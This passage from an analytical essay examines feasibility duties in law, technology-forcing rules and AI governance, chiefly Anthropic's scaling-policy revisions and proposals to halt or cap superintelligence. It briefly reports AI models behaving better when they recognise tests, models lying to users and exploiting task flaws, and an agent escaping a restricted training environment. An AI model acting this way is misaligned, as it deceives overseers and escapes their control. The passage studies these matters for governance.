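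Courts also excuse some failures after the fact. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a music hall burned down shortly before a series of concerts, and an English court released both sides from the contract. This defence of impossibility is narrow. Extra expense is not usually enough, and people generally can't rely on an impossibility that they caused. When the European Commission orders a country to recover an illegal subsidy, the EU's Court of Justice excuses a failure only with proof that recovery is absolutely impossible.

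Some courts have held people liable even when they could not have obeyed the law. In 1933 an English appeal court upheld the conviction of a Frenchwoman, Larsonneur, for being in the United Kingdom without permission, although the Irish authorities had deported her there against her will.

The defence of impossibility determines who bears a loss, but does not supply what is missing. Taylor still had no hall for his concerts after Caldwell's burned down. If a court excused an AI provider because nobody could have overseen its system, the people it harmed would be no better protected. The provider's case would also be weaker than Caldwell's, because he could not have foreseen the fire, but a provider can test its oversight before selling the system.

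### Limits written into the duty

Lawmakers can also limit the duty when they write it. British employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that this requires less than everything physically possible. An employer may omit a precaution, but only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a criminal case under the modern statute, the employer must prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The European Commission challenged the phrase as too lenient, but the Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007.

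A duty to do what is "feasible" can be stricter. A US law requires regulators to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the US Supreme Court took "feasible" to mean capable of being done, so the regulators didn't have to show that the benefits of their limit on the dust outweighed its costs, although the industry had to be able to afford to comply. A duty to do what is "technically feasible" seems not to depend even on what people can afford.

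The example of the bank that could tolerate missing only 10 of its AI agents' 10,000 harmful acts a year shows how much the wording can matter. Suppose vendors sell five different monitors for £10 million a year each. If the first misses 500 acts and each additional monitor halves the number missed, all five together miss about 31.

If each miss costs £100,000, the fourth monitor would prevent about £6 million of losses and the fifth about £3 million. Suppose also that a court considers a precaution grossly disproportionate if it costs more than three times the losses it prevents.

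| Wording of the duty | What the bank must do | Harmful acts missed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 10 misses, without exception | Keep agents away from payments until monitors improve | None, because agents handle no payments |
| No more than 10 misses, with impossibility as a complete defence | Perhaps nothing, if the court ignores the option of not using agents | Up to 10,000 |
| As few misses as technically feasible | Install all five monitors | About 31 |
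| As few misses as reasonably practicable | Install four monitors | About 63 |
| Oversight that is effective and commensurate with the risk | Keep agents away from payments if the regulator compares the monitors with the need; perhaps install all five if it compares them with the best available | None, or about 31 |

In every row, the bank needs to miss no more than 10 acts. The feasibility wording allows it to miss 30 and still comply with the law, and the practicability wording allows it to miss 60. A customer would therefore be wrong to conclude that the bank was safe enough because a regulator had correctly certified that it complied.

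Another option is to replace a required result with a required effort. The Digital Omnibus did this to a separate duty in the AI Act, which concerns how well staff understand AI. Companies used to have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, as far as they could. They now have to take measures to support it, and don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Almost any company can do that, whether or not its staff end up understanding the systems they use. (Article 26 still requires competence in the people who oversee high-risk systems.)

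The same law also makes permission to sell some AI systems depend on whether their safeguards work. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not sell an AI system in the EU if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider therefore can't sell the system if even the best existing safeguards aren't good enough.

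## What happens when a requirement comes before the means to meet it

Lawmakers sometimes require a safeguard that nobody has invented yet, hoping that companies will invent it so they can keep selling. Lawyers call this a technology-forcing rule. The need for a safeguard can help cause its invention this way, because the rule gives companies a reason to pay for research, though the research may not succeed.

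### How a penalty pays for research

Suppose a carmaker could spend £40 million on research that would raise its chance of having a cleaner engine by a certain date from 10 to 60 percent. Customers care little about exhaust, so a cleaner engine would earn the company only £20 million more. The research would add half of that, £10 million, to its expected income, so the company would not do it. If the government would fine the company £200 million for missing the date, success would be worth £220 million and the research would be worth £110 million, which is more than it costs.

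In general, the research pays for itself when

Δp × (V + qF) > C

Here Δp is the increase in the chance of success, V is what the carmaker earns from customers if it succeeds, F is the fine, q is the chance that the government collects it, and C is the cost of the research. With these figures, the carmaker goes ahead only if it thinks q is above 30 percent. A huge fine has little effect if nobody expects the government to collect it.

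A fine also has no useful effect if Δp is zero, because the rule works by encouraging effort. When no amount of research could produce the engine, a larger fine only makes failure more expensive.

Companies can also influence q. A government can fine one carmaker that lags behind the rest, but it will hesitate to shut down a whole industry, so carmakers may be safer if none of them meets the requirement. Once one carmaker meets it, the others lose that protection.

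### The catalytic converter

In December 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require cuts of about 90 percent in the pollution from new cars. Carmakers had to reduce carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 1976. They faced penalties of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits, more than twice the price of a typical new car. Congress based the 90 percent figure on estimates of how clean the air had to be to protect health, not on what engineers thought they could do. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the work on the law, told the Senate that industries might be asked to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

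The carmakers objected that they couldn't comply in time, but they might have said so even if they could. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued them, accusing them of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls. They settled the case without admitting guilt.

In case the carmakers were right, the law let a company ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for one more year if it could show that it had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available. The EPA refused the first requests in 1972. A federal court ordered it to reconsider, and in 1973 the EPA granted the extra year but set interim limits for 1975. To meet them, carmakers fitted most of their new American models with catalytic converters, which use metals such as platinum to turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water.

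After further delays, the full limit on unburnt fuel took effect in 1980, five years late, and the one on carbon monoxide in 1981, six years late. Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides, and carmakers did not have to meet the original figure until the mid-1990s. By the EPA's estimate, new cars now emit about 99 percent less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did.

This is rightly the standard example of successful technology-forcing, but the engineers did not start from nothing. Eugene Houdry, a French engineer, had patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s. The main obstacle was lead in petrol, which ruins the catalyst, so the EPA ordered filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974. Honda built an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter, which made it harder for Detroit's carmakers to argue that the limits were impossible to meet.

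### California's electric cars

In 1990 California's air regulator went further and ordered the seven largest carmakers to ensure that 2 percent of the cars they offered in the state in 1998 had no exhaust emissions, rising to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars, and General Motors had shown a promising prototype in January 1990. The regulator could fine a company $5,000 for each car it fell short.

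Batteries improved too slowly to meet the quotas. In 1995 a panel of experts advised the regulator that better ones would not be ready in commercial quantities until about 2001. In March 1996 the regulator withdrew the quotas for 1998 to 2002, and the carmakers agreed to put a small number of electric cars on the road instead. Some carmakers later sued over the remaining quota, and the regulator rewrote it so that they could comply largely with hybrids and a few hydrogen cars. General Motors took back the roughly 1,100 electric cars it had leased to drivers and crushed most of them.

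The regulator revived the idea in 2012, with quotas rising to about 15 percent by 2025, and in 2022 it set a target of 100 percent by 2035. (In 2025 Congress revoked the federal permission that California needs to enforce the newer target, and the state sued.) Emission-free cars passed 10 percent of new sales in California in 2021, 18 years after the original deadline.

It is hard to say how much of this the rule caused. Lithium-ion batteries first improved because people wanted lighter laptops and phones, and their price fell by nearly 90 percent in the 2010s as factories multiplied. But the quotas helped create a market. Tesla, for example, earned money in its early years by selling surplus credits to carmakers that had missed their quotas. So the requirement probably eventually helped produce the means to meet it, but the 1990 quota would have been a very poor forecast for 2003.

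### Software for a missile shield

A government can also pay for the research directly. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and his administration started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to build a shield that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Few people doubted that a working shield would be worth having.

David Parnas, a leading software engineer who had worked on military projects for years, joined a panel advising SDI on computing in 1985. He resigned within weeks and explained why in a set of short essays, "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems". He argued that nobody would ever have good grounds to trust the software that had to identify the missiles and aim the weapons:

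- The programmers could not know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like.
- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions, because that would take a nuclear attack.
- The battle would be over before anyone could fix a fault, whereas programmers normally fix large programs over years of use.
- The enemy would be trying to make the system fail, for example by destroying some of its computers.

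Parnas argued that the software's makers could never know that it would work, and that a president could not plan a nuclear strategy around a shield like that. He did not claim that the software was certain to fail. In terms of the five claims about control, the shield might have worked without anyone being able to show that it would.

Another group of experts advising SDI replied in December 1985 that the software could be built if designers split the system into loosely connected parts, so that no single program had to run the whole battle. That would have made each part simpler, but nobody could have tested the whole system under attack. Better tools for proving software correct would not have removed the difficulty either, because such proofs need an exact specification, and the designers would not have had one for Soviet decoys.

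The United States spent about $30 billion on the programme before ending it in 1993 without a shield against a full-scale attack. Cost, physics and the end of the Cold War all contributed, so the outcome does not prove Parnas right about the software. His argument is still an example of a limit that funding can't remove, because the better sensors and faster computers that money can buy would not have made a realistic test possible.

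### Scanning encrypted messages

Britain's Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, takes a different approach to a missing technology. It lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order messaging companies to scan private messages and public posts for images of child sexual abuse, and fine those that disobey up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. These services could comply only by checking messages on people's phones before encrypting them, or by giving up the encryption. WhatsApp and Signal both said they would rather leave Britain than weaken their encryption.

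In September 2023, shortly before the bill passed, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom would issue such an order only if it was technically feasible and an accredited technology met minimum standards of accuracy. If no such technology existed, Ofcom could not require companies to use it. Ministers still kept the power in the bill and insisted that their policy had not changed.

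An accuracy requirement is hard to meet on a service this large. If people send a billion images a day and a scanner flags one innocent image in a million, it flags 1,000 innocent images every day. Engineers may be able to reduce that number. Critics also object that scanning messages before they are encrypted defeats the purpose of encryption, however accurate the scanner is, and better engineering can't answer that objection.

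The minister's assurance protects companies from an impossible order, but it also removes most of the pressure on them to invent the technology. In the formula, q is zero until the technology exists, so a company that dislikes scanning has reason to hope that nobody develops it. The Act also gives Ofcom a stronger power to order a company to use its best endeavours to develop or find suitable technology. Such an order would be fully technology-forcing, even though the company would have to make the effort without being required to succeed.

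### Anthropic's scaling policy

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic imposed a technology-forcing rule on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy made safeguards a condition of training and releasing more capable models. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model able to help people make biological weapons, for example, required ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", according to the first version of the policy, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

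Looking back, Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a "forcing function", meaning that staff would work faster on safeguards if the company could not launch a model without them. The company also hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that governments would turn it into law. Anthropic specified ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It already expected that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped that by then the danger would be obvious enough for governments to help.

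Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the policy. If the company had paused, it would have lost revenue and perhaps its place among the leading developers, while breaking the policy would have somewhat damaged its reputation. The q in the formula therefore depended mostly on Anthropic's own willingness to stop.

#### The safeguards that proved feasible

ASL-3 worked out much as Anthropic had hoped. In October 2024, the company published a plan with four layers (Anthropic, 2026): controls on who gets access, filters on prompts and answers in real time, slower checks of finished conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic says that ASL-3 "did prove feasible" at a reasonable cost, and that it developed better filters to comply. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted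 broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement, and some companies have added similar filters against biological weapons.

This is the company's own account, and nobody can observe how good the filters would have been without the rule. Anthropic also adjusted the rule. A review of the first year found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

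In May 2025, the month it switched on ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its standard for security against theft to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to stop. The company argued that a few dishonest employees would add little to the danger from biological weapons, which came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters. That reason may be good, but the timing shows how much easier it is for a company to comply with a rule it can change.

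#### What version 3.0 changed

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

It divides safeguards into two lists. The first contains what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, including keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will promote but "cannot commit to following" alone. Security against theft by hostile states is now on the second list.

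Anthropic gives several reasons. Its thresholds proved hard to apply. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had also done less than the company expected. Finally, the higher safeguards "might prove outright impossible" without collective action. For example, the company quotes the research organisation RAND, which grades the security of AI models from SL1 to SL5. RAND considers SL5, which would stop the most important operations of the most capable states, "currently not possible".

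Anthropic moved security roughly in line with SL4 to the industry list. RAND's remark is about SL5, one level up, so it doesn't show that SL4 is out of reach for Anthropic or anyone else. SL4 may be too expensive for a company whose competitors don't pay for it, but that wouldn't make it technically impossible.

Even if a safeguard were impossible, Anthropic could still have kept its old promise by not training the model. Its real argument for dropping the promise was that keeping it might do harm.

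Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

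Whether the argument succeeds depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose other developers' models carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's next model would add 2 percentage points. Going ahead would lower the total risk to 9 percent if Anthropic's research and example reduced the others' risk to 7 percent, but would raise it to 11 percent if they reduced the others' risk only to 9 percent. A company in this position has a strong financial interest in believing that going ahead lowers the risk.

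The policy still requires Anthropic to delay a model in two situations that involve the most capable systems. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic must do at least as well. Neither situation applies in a close race against a careless competitor.

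#### Three options

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, assessed the change soon afterwards. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had three options:

- It could keep the promise and really pause when it lacked the safeguards. It would then fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
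- It could keep the promise and use an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. That would tempt the company to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot.
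- It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the last of these because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow. They give weight to the measures Anthropic added. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models if they pose significant extra risks, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. It did not lower any safeguard that was already in place.

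However, their first reaction was rather negative, and they still have concerns. They think that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. They add that if the company believes only regulation can solve the collective problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

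The three options leave out a time-limited delay. A company can pause for a few weeks or months to improve its safeguards without giving up the race, as Anthropic did later in the year.

#### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many critics had taken the 2023 policy as a binding promise, partly because Anthropic's staff described it that way. When someone complained that the policy did not specify when the company would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company quoted by thezvi, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, says the company used these commitments to recruit people who cared about safety, to dismiss its critics, and to argue for voluntary measures at a time when governments were more willing to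 regulate.

The company's defenders point out that the policy always allowed revisions. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that the new version was a U-turn. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks version 3.0 is a better policy, but he says that the early text and many employees' statements presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments. He says this reflected poor judgement and includes himself among those who acted poorly.

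The two sides partly agree about the decision. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company to account for breaking a promise. thezvi takes a similar view and gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to break the policy in practice. He predicts that competitors' behaviour will now serve as an excuse for almost anything, and says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost.

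The critics are right that people outside Anthropic can no longer rely on the policy as a sign of what the company would do under pressure. A promise that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep is very little evidence of that. Chris Painter of METR, which independently evaluates AI models, has the more practical worry that without thresholds that trigger a halt, danger may increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

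#### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how hard such thresholds are to design. Under the policy in force in early 2026, a model crossed it if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic then had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

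Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. An observed or expected doubling in the rate of AI progress would also cross it, if automation is a plausible cause. If the inputs to AI normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean an improvement of about 81-fold (9 × 9). The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

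In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company's filing to investors based this on "what we expect from future models", not on current ones. The documentation for its newest model, dated the day before, concludes that this model had probably not met the threshold.

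Under the 2023 approach, an event like this could have required a pause. Under version 3.4, it triggers work on security, more thorough logging of the company's AI development, and outside review of Risk Reports that the company has heavily redacted. Version 3.4 requires a delay only in the two situations involving competitors.

#### The delay of November 2026

Even so, Anthropic did delay a model. In April it had made explicit in its policy that it might pause even when no rule required it. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we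 had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

This follows the logic of the 2023 policy on a smaller scale. The company set a standard it could not yet meet, delayed training until it could, and moved people to the work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already transferred to safety and security, that more than 100 others were to follow, and that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. But Anthropic chose its own standard and will decide for itself when it has met it.

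Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the business. That weakens the claim that a company can't pause alone, at least for pauses this short.

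As for a longer halt, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He believes people can build it safely because, he argues, the risks depend on developers' choices. Careful choices may well reduce the risk, but his argument doesn't show by how much.

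The non-binding goals have had some success too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months before its target date. The goal was for the system to match everything participants in its bug bounty could find. The company already had a technical path in mind and "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so the goal was less ambitious than SL5 security would be.

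### Why some requirements produced the means

The cases differ in ways that help to explain their outcomes.

| Requirement | Known technical path? | Failure easy to see? | Credible deadline? | Could one actor comply alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | Yes, once petrol was free of lead | Yes, by measuring exhaust | Partly: several delays, with interim limits | Yes, with unleaded petrol on sale |
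| California's electric cars, 1990 | Partly: the cars worked but the batteries were poor | Yes, by counting cars | No | Yes, if customers would buy them |
| SDI, 1983 | Not for trustworthy software | Only in a nuclear war | None | No: the enemy could adapt |
| Scanning of encrypted messages, 2023 | Disputed | Partly | None | Yes, but users could switch to another app |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | Yes | Partly | Yes: no safeguards, no launch | Yes |
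| Anthropic's higher levels | Not for SL5 | Often not | No: dropped before it applied | Perhaps not |

Whether engineers already know a way to meet the requirement seems to matter most. Carmakers had the catalytic converter, and Anthropic had published a plan for ASL-3 seven months before it switched the safeguards on. In both cases the rule led engineers to turn a promising idea into a working product. None of these rules led to a technology that engineers had no idea how to build. Six cases are too few to prove that a rule never could, but they are a reason to check what engineers already have before relying on a deadline.

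When failure is hard to see, a rule may produce only the appearance of success. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. AI models that behave better when they recognise a test pose the same problem, even if no engineer intended it. Theft of a model is even harder to detect, because the thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

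The kind of deadline also matters. The carmakers' deadline was a fixed date, the 1975 model year, while Anthropic's duties began only when a model crossed a threshold, as judged by the company itself. If crossing the threshold means expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason to find that no model has crossed it yet. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic itself cited this incentive as an argument for changing the policy.

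When Congress postponed the exhaust limits, several more years of dirtier air harmed people, but the country could still clean the air afterwards. If a safeguard against an irreversible catastrophe arrives six years late, there may be no second chance, unless the dangerous systems are held back until it is ready.

Finally, the Clean Air Act applied to every company that sold cars in the United States, so no carmaker lost sales to a dirtier and cheaper competitor, whereas Anthropic's policy applied only to Anthropic. Amodei now wants a similar law for AI. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the law would block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would keep a careful American company from losing ground to a careless one at home, but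 it would not show either company how to build SL5 security.

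## What to do if a needed safeguard cannot be had

A law that bound every American developer would still leave open what people should do if nobody can build a needed safeguard in time. Many campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence until someone shows that people can control it. The leading American companies would rather keep building more capable systems in stages, with proven safeguards at each stage. Other researchers expect safeguards to stay imperfect and want society to get better at coping with the harm. Each of these remedies also has to be feasible, and the need for a remedy doesn't show that it is available, just as the need to control AI doesn't show that AI can be controlled.

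### Prohibition until someone shows control

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes the simplest proposal: a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. People can sign it without agreeing with Yampolskiy that control is impossible.

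The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has a bleaker view of the need. Its researchers write in *The Problem* (2024) that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others, gives some of the evidence. Engineers can't write a goal directly into a trained network, and current models lie to users and exploit flaws in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. This is good evidence that developers lack full control of today's models, but weaker evidence about what they could achieve in twenty years. The case for a halt doesn't depend on extinction being likely, however. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance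 would be unacceptable, since nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller.

Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that "there does not yet exist the political will". They mostly keep the question of whether the treaty is feasible separate from whether it is needed. They come closest to inferring feasibility from need when they predict that other countries will sign "once they understand AI risks better". A government could understand the risks and still refuse, because it expects others to cheat or prefers to accept them. The security guarantees and sanctions that the paper also proposes are better reasons to expect countries to join.

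In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls for "governments to act now". His title implies that a prohibition is feasible now but may not be later. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team, examines what could make restraint harder later even for governments that want it, including the spread of chips to more places and the use of AI to speed up AI research. If they are right, a halt may be feasible this year but no longer feasible by the time everyone agrees that it is necessary.

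Some legislators have taken up the idea. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both the United States and Britain. The British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament could make it illegal to build superintelligence in Britain, but it can't stop anyone in California or Beijing, which is presumably why the MPs and peers also asked for an international agreement.

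A ban also needs a workable definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the American bill, as its own sponsors describe it, would cover systems people already use. If so, the sponsors need to redraft the bill. The objection has no bearing on whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

### Whether anyone could verify a halt

The best evidence that a halt is enforceable concerns computer chips. Developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips to train a leading model, and only a few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues therefore want a coalition led by the United States and China to find the chips and watch what people do with them. Their draft agreement has three main limits:

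- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- Anyone who uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.

If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly two years to reach the upper limit, so it would be tolerable if inspectors missed a few small clusters. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach it in about 12 days. It would use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes, which is noticeable in a house but not in a factory, so the coalition would have to combine electricity data with sales records, spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

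Once inspectors have found the chips, they also have to tell whether a data centre is running an old model, which the agreement allows, or training a new one. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, calls this "a challenge, but not an insurmountable one" and says that it requires physical access to existing chips. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that some verification methods may not prove feasible.

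Research is the harder problem. Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips, and that better algorithms make every chip that escapes the inspectors more dangerous. (Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but he writes here only for himself.) Suppose that secret research makes training three times as efficient each year. After around 15 months, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would match the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many. Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous research as well, but research that needs only a few people and a whiteboard is difficult to inspect.

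Judging from the history of arms control, it seems plausible that inspectors could verify a halt to very large AI training runs, at least for some years, but doubtful that they could verify a halt to research. International inspectors confirmed in 2023 that countries had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. But the 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nobody has yet tried to verify either kind of halt between rivals who expect each other to cheat.

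Governments can improve these odds before deciding whether to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out technical measures that would let governments halt such activities. Carlsmith calls developing this ability "building the brakes". He thinks the case for having the option is quite strong, though he has doubts about many of the ways governments might use it.

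### Advancing by thresholds

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that nobody pass a limit without demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. They think the limits are necessary even if developers succeed in giving AI good goals, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

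Altman and Brockman also write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken at face value, this means they accept the duty not to build what they cannot control. But the preference affects what OpenAI does only if somebody concludes that control is about to be lost, and they don't say who that would be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't specify the first limit, a body to check compliance, or a penalty. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the whole proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits".

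That is too harsh, since a vague limit can be made precise. Altman and Brockman also offer some evidence that a company can stop for a while. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't think this is enough. In Mowshowitz's (2026) paraphrase, in *An Alien Mind*, he says that OpenAI will hold back as needed but can't solve the problem alone, so the proposal needs the other companies to agree. Altman and Brockman write that every leading lab should be willing to give up superintelligence rather than human control, but some labs may not be willing.

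Thresholds also depend on people who can tell when a model has reached one. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) says the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dismantled the team that did this job. And small risks add up over successive thresholds, as they do over successive rewrites of a self-improving system.

#### Perplexity as the yardstick

Pachocki suggests measuring AI progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (or part of a word). If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, then

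loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He agrees on the need, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems building ever better AI systems with nobody supervising. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in using this measure as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable because it leaves out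 reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. Companies could easily game it, for example by making a model look worse at predicting the test text without making it less useful. And a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best models overall. If that held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer, and companies that could improve their models only through later training would probably put more effort into it. A cap could therefore slow progress, but it couldn't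 hold capabilities at a chosen level.

#### How much delay is enough

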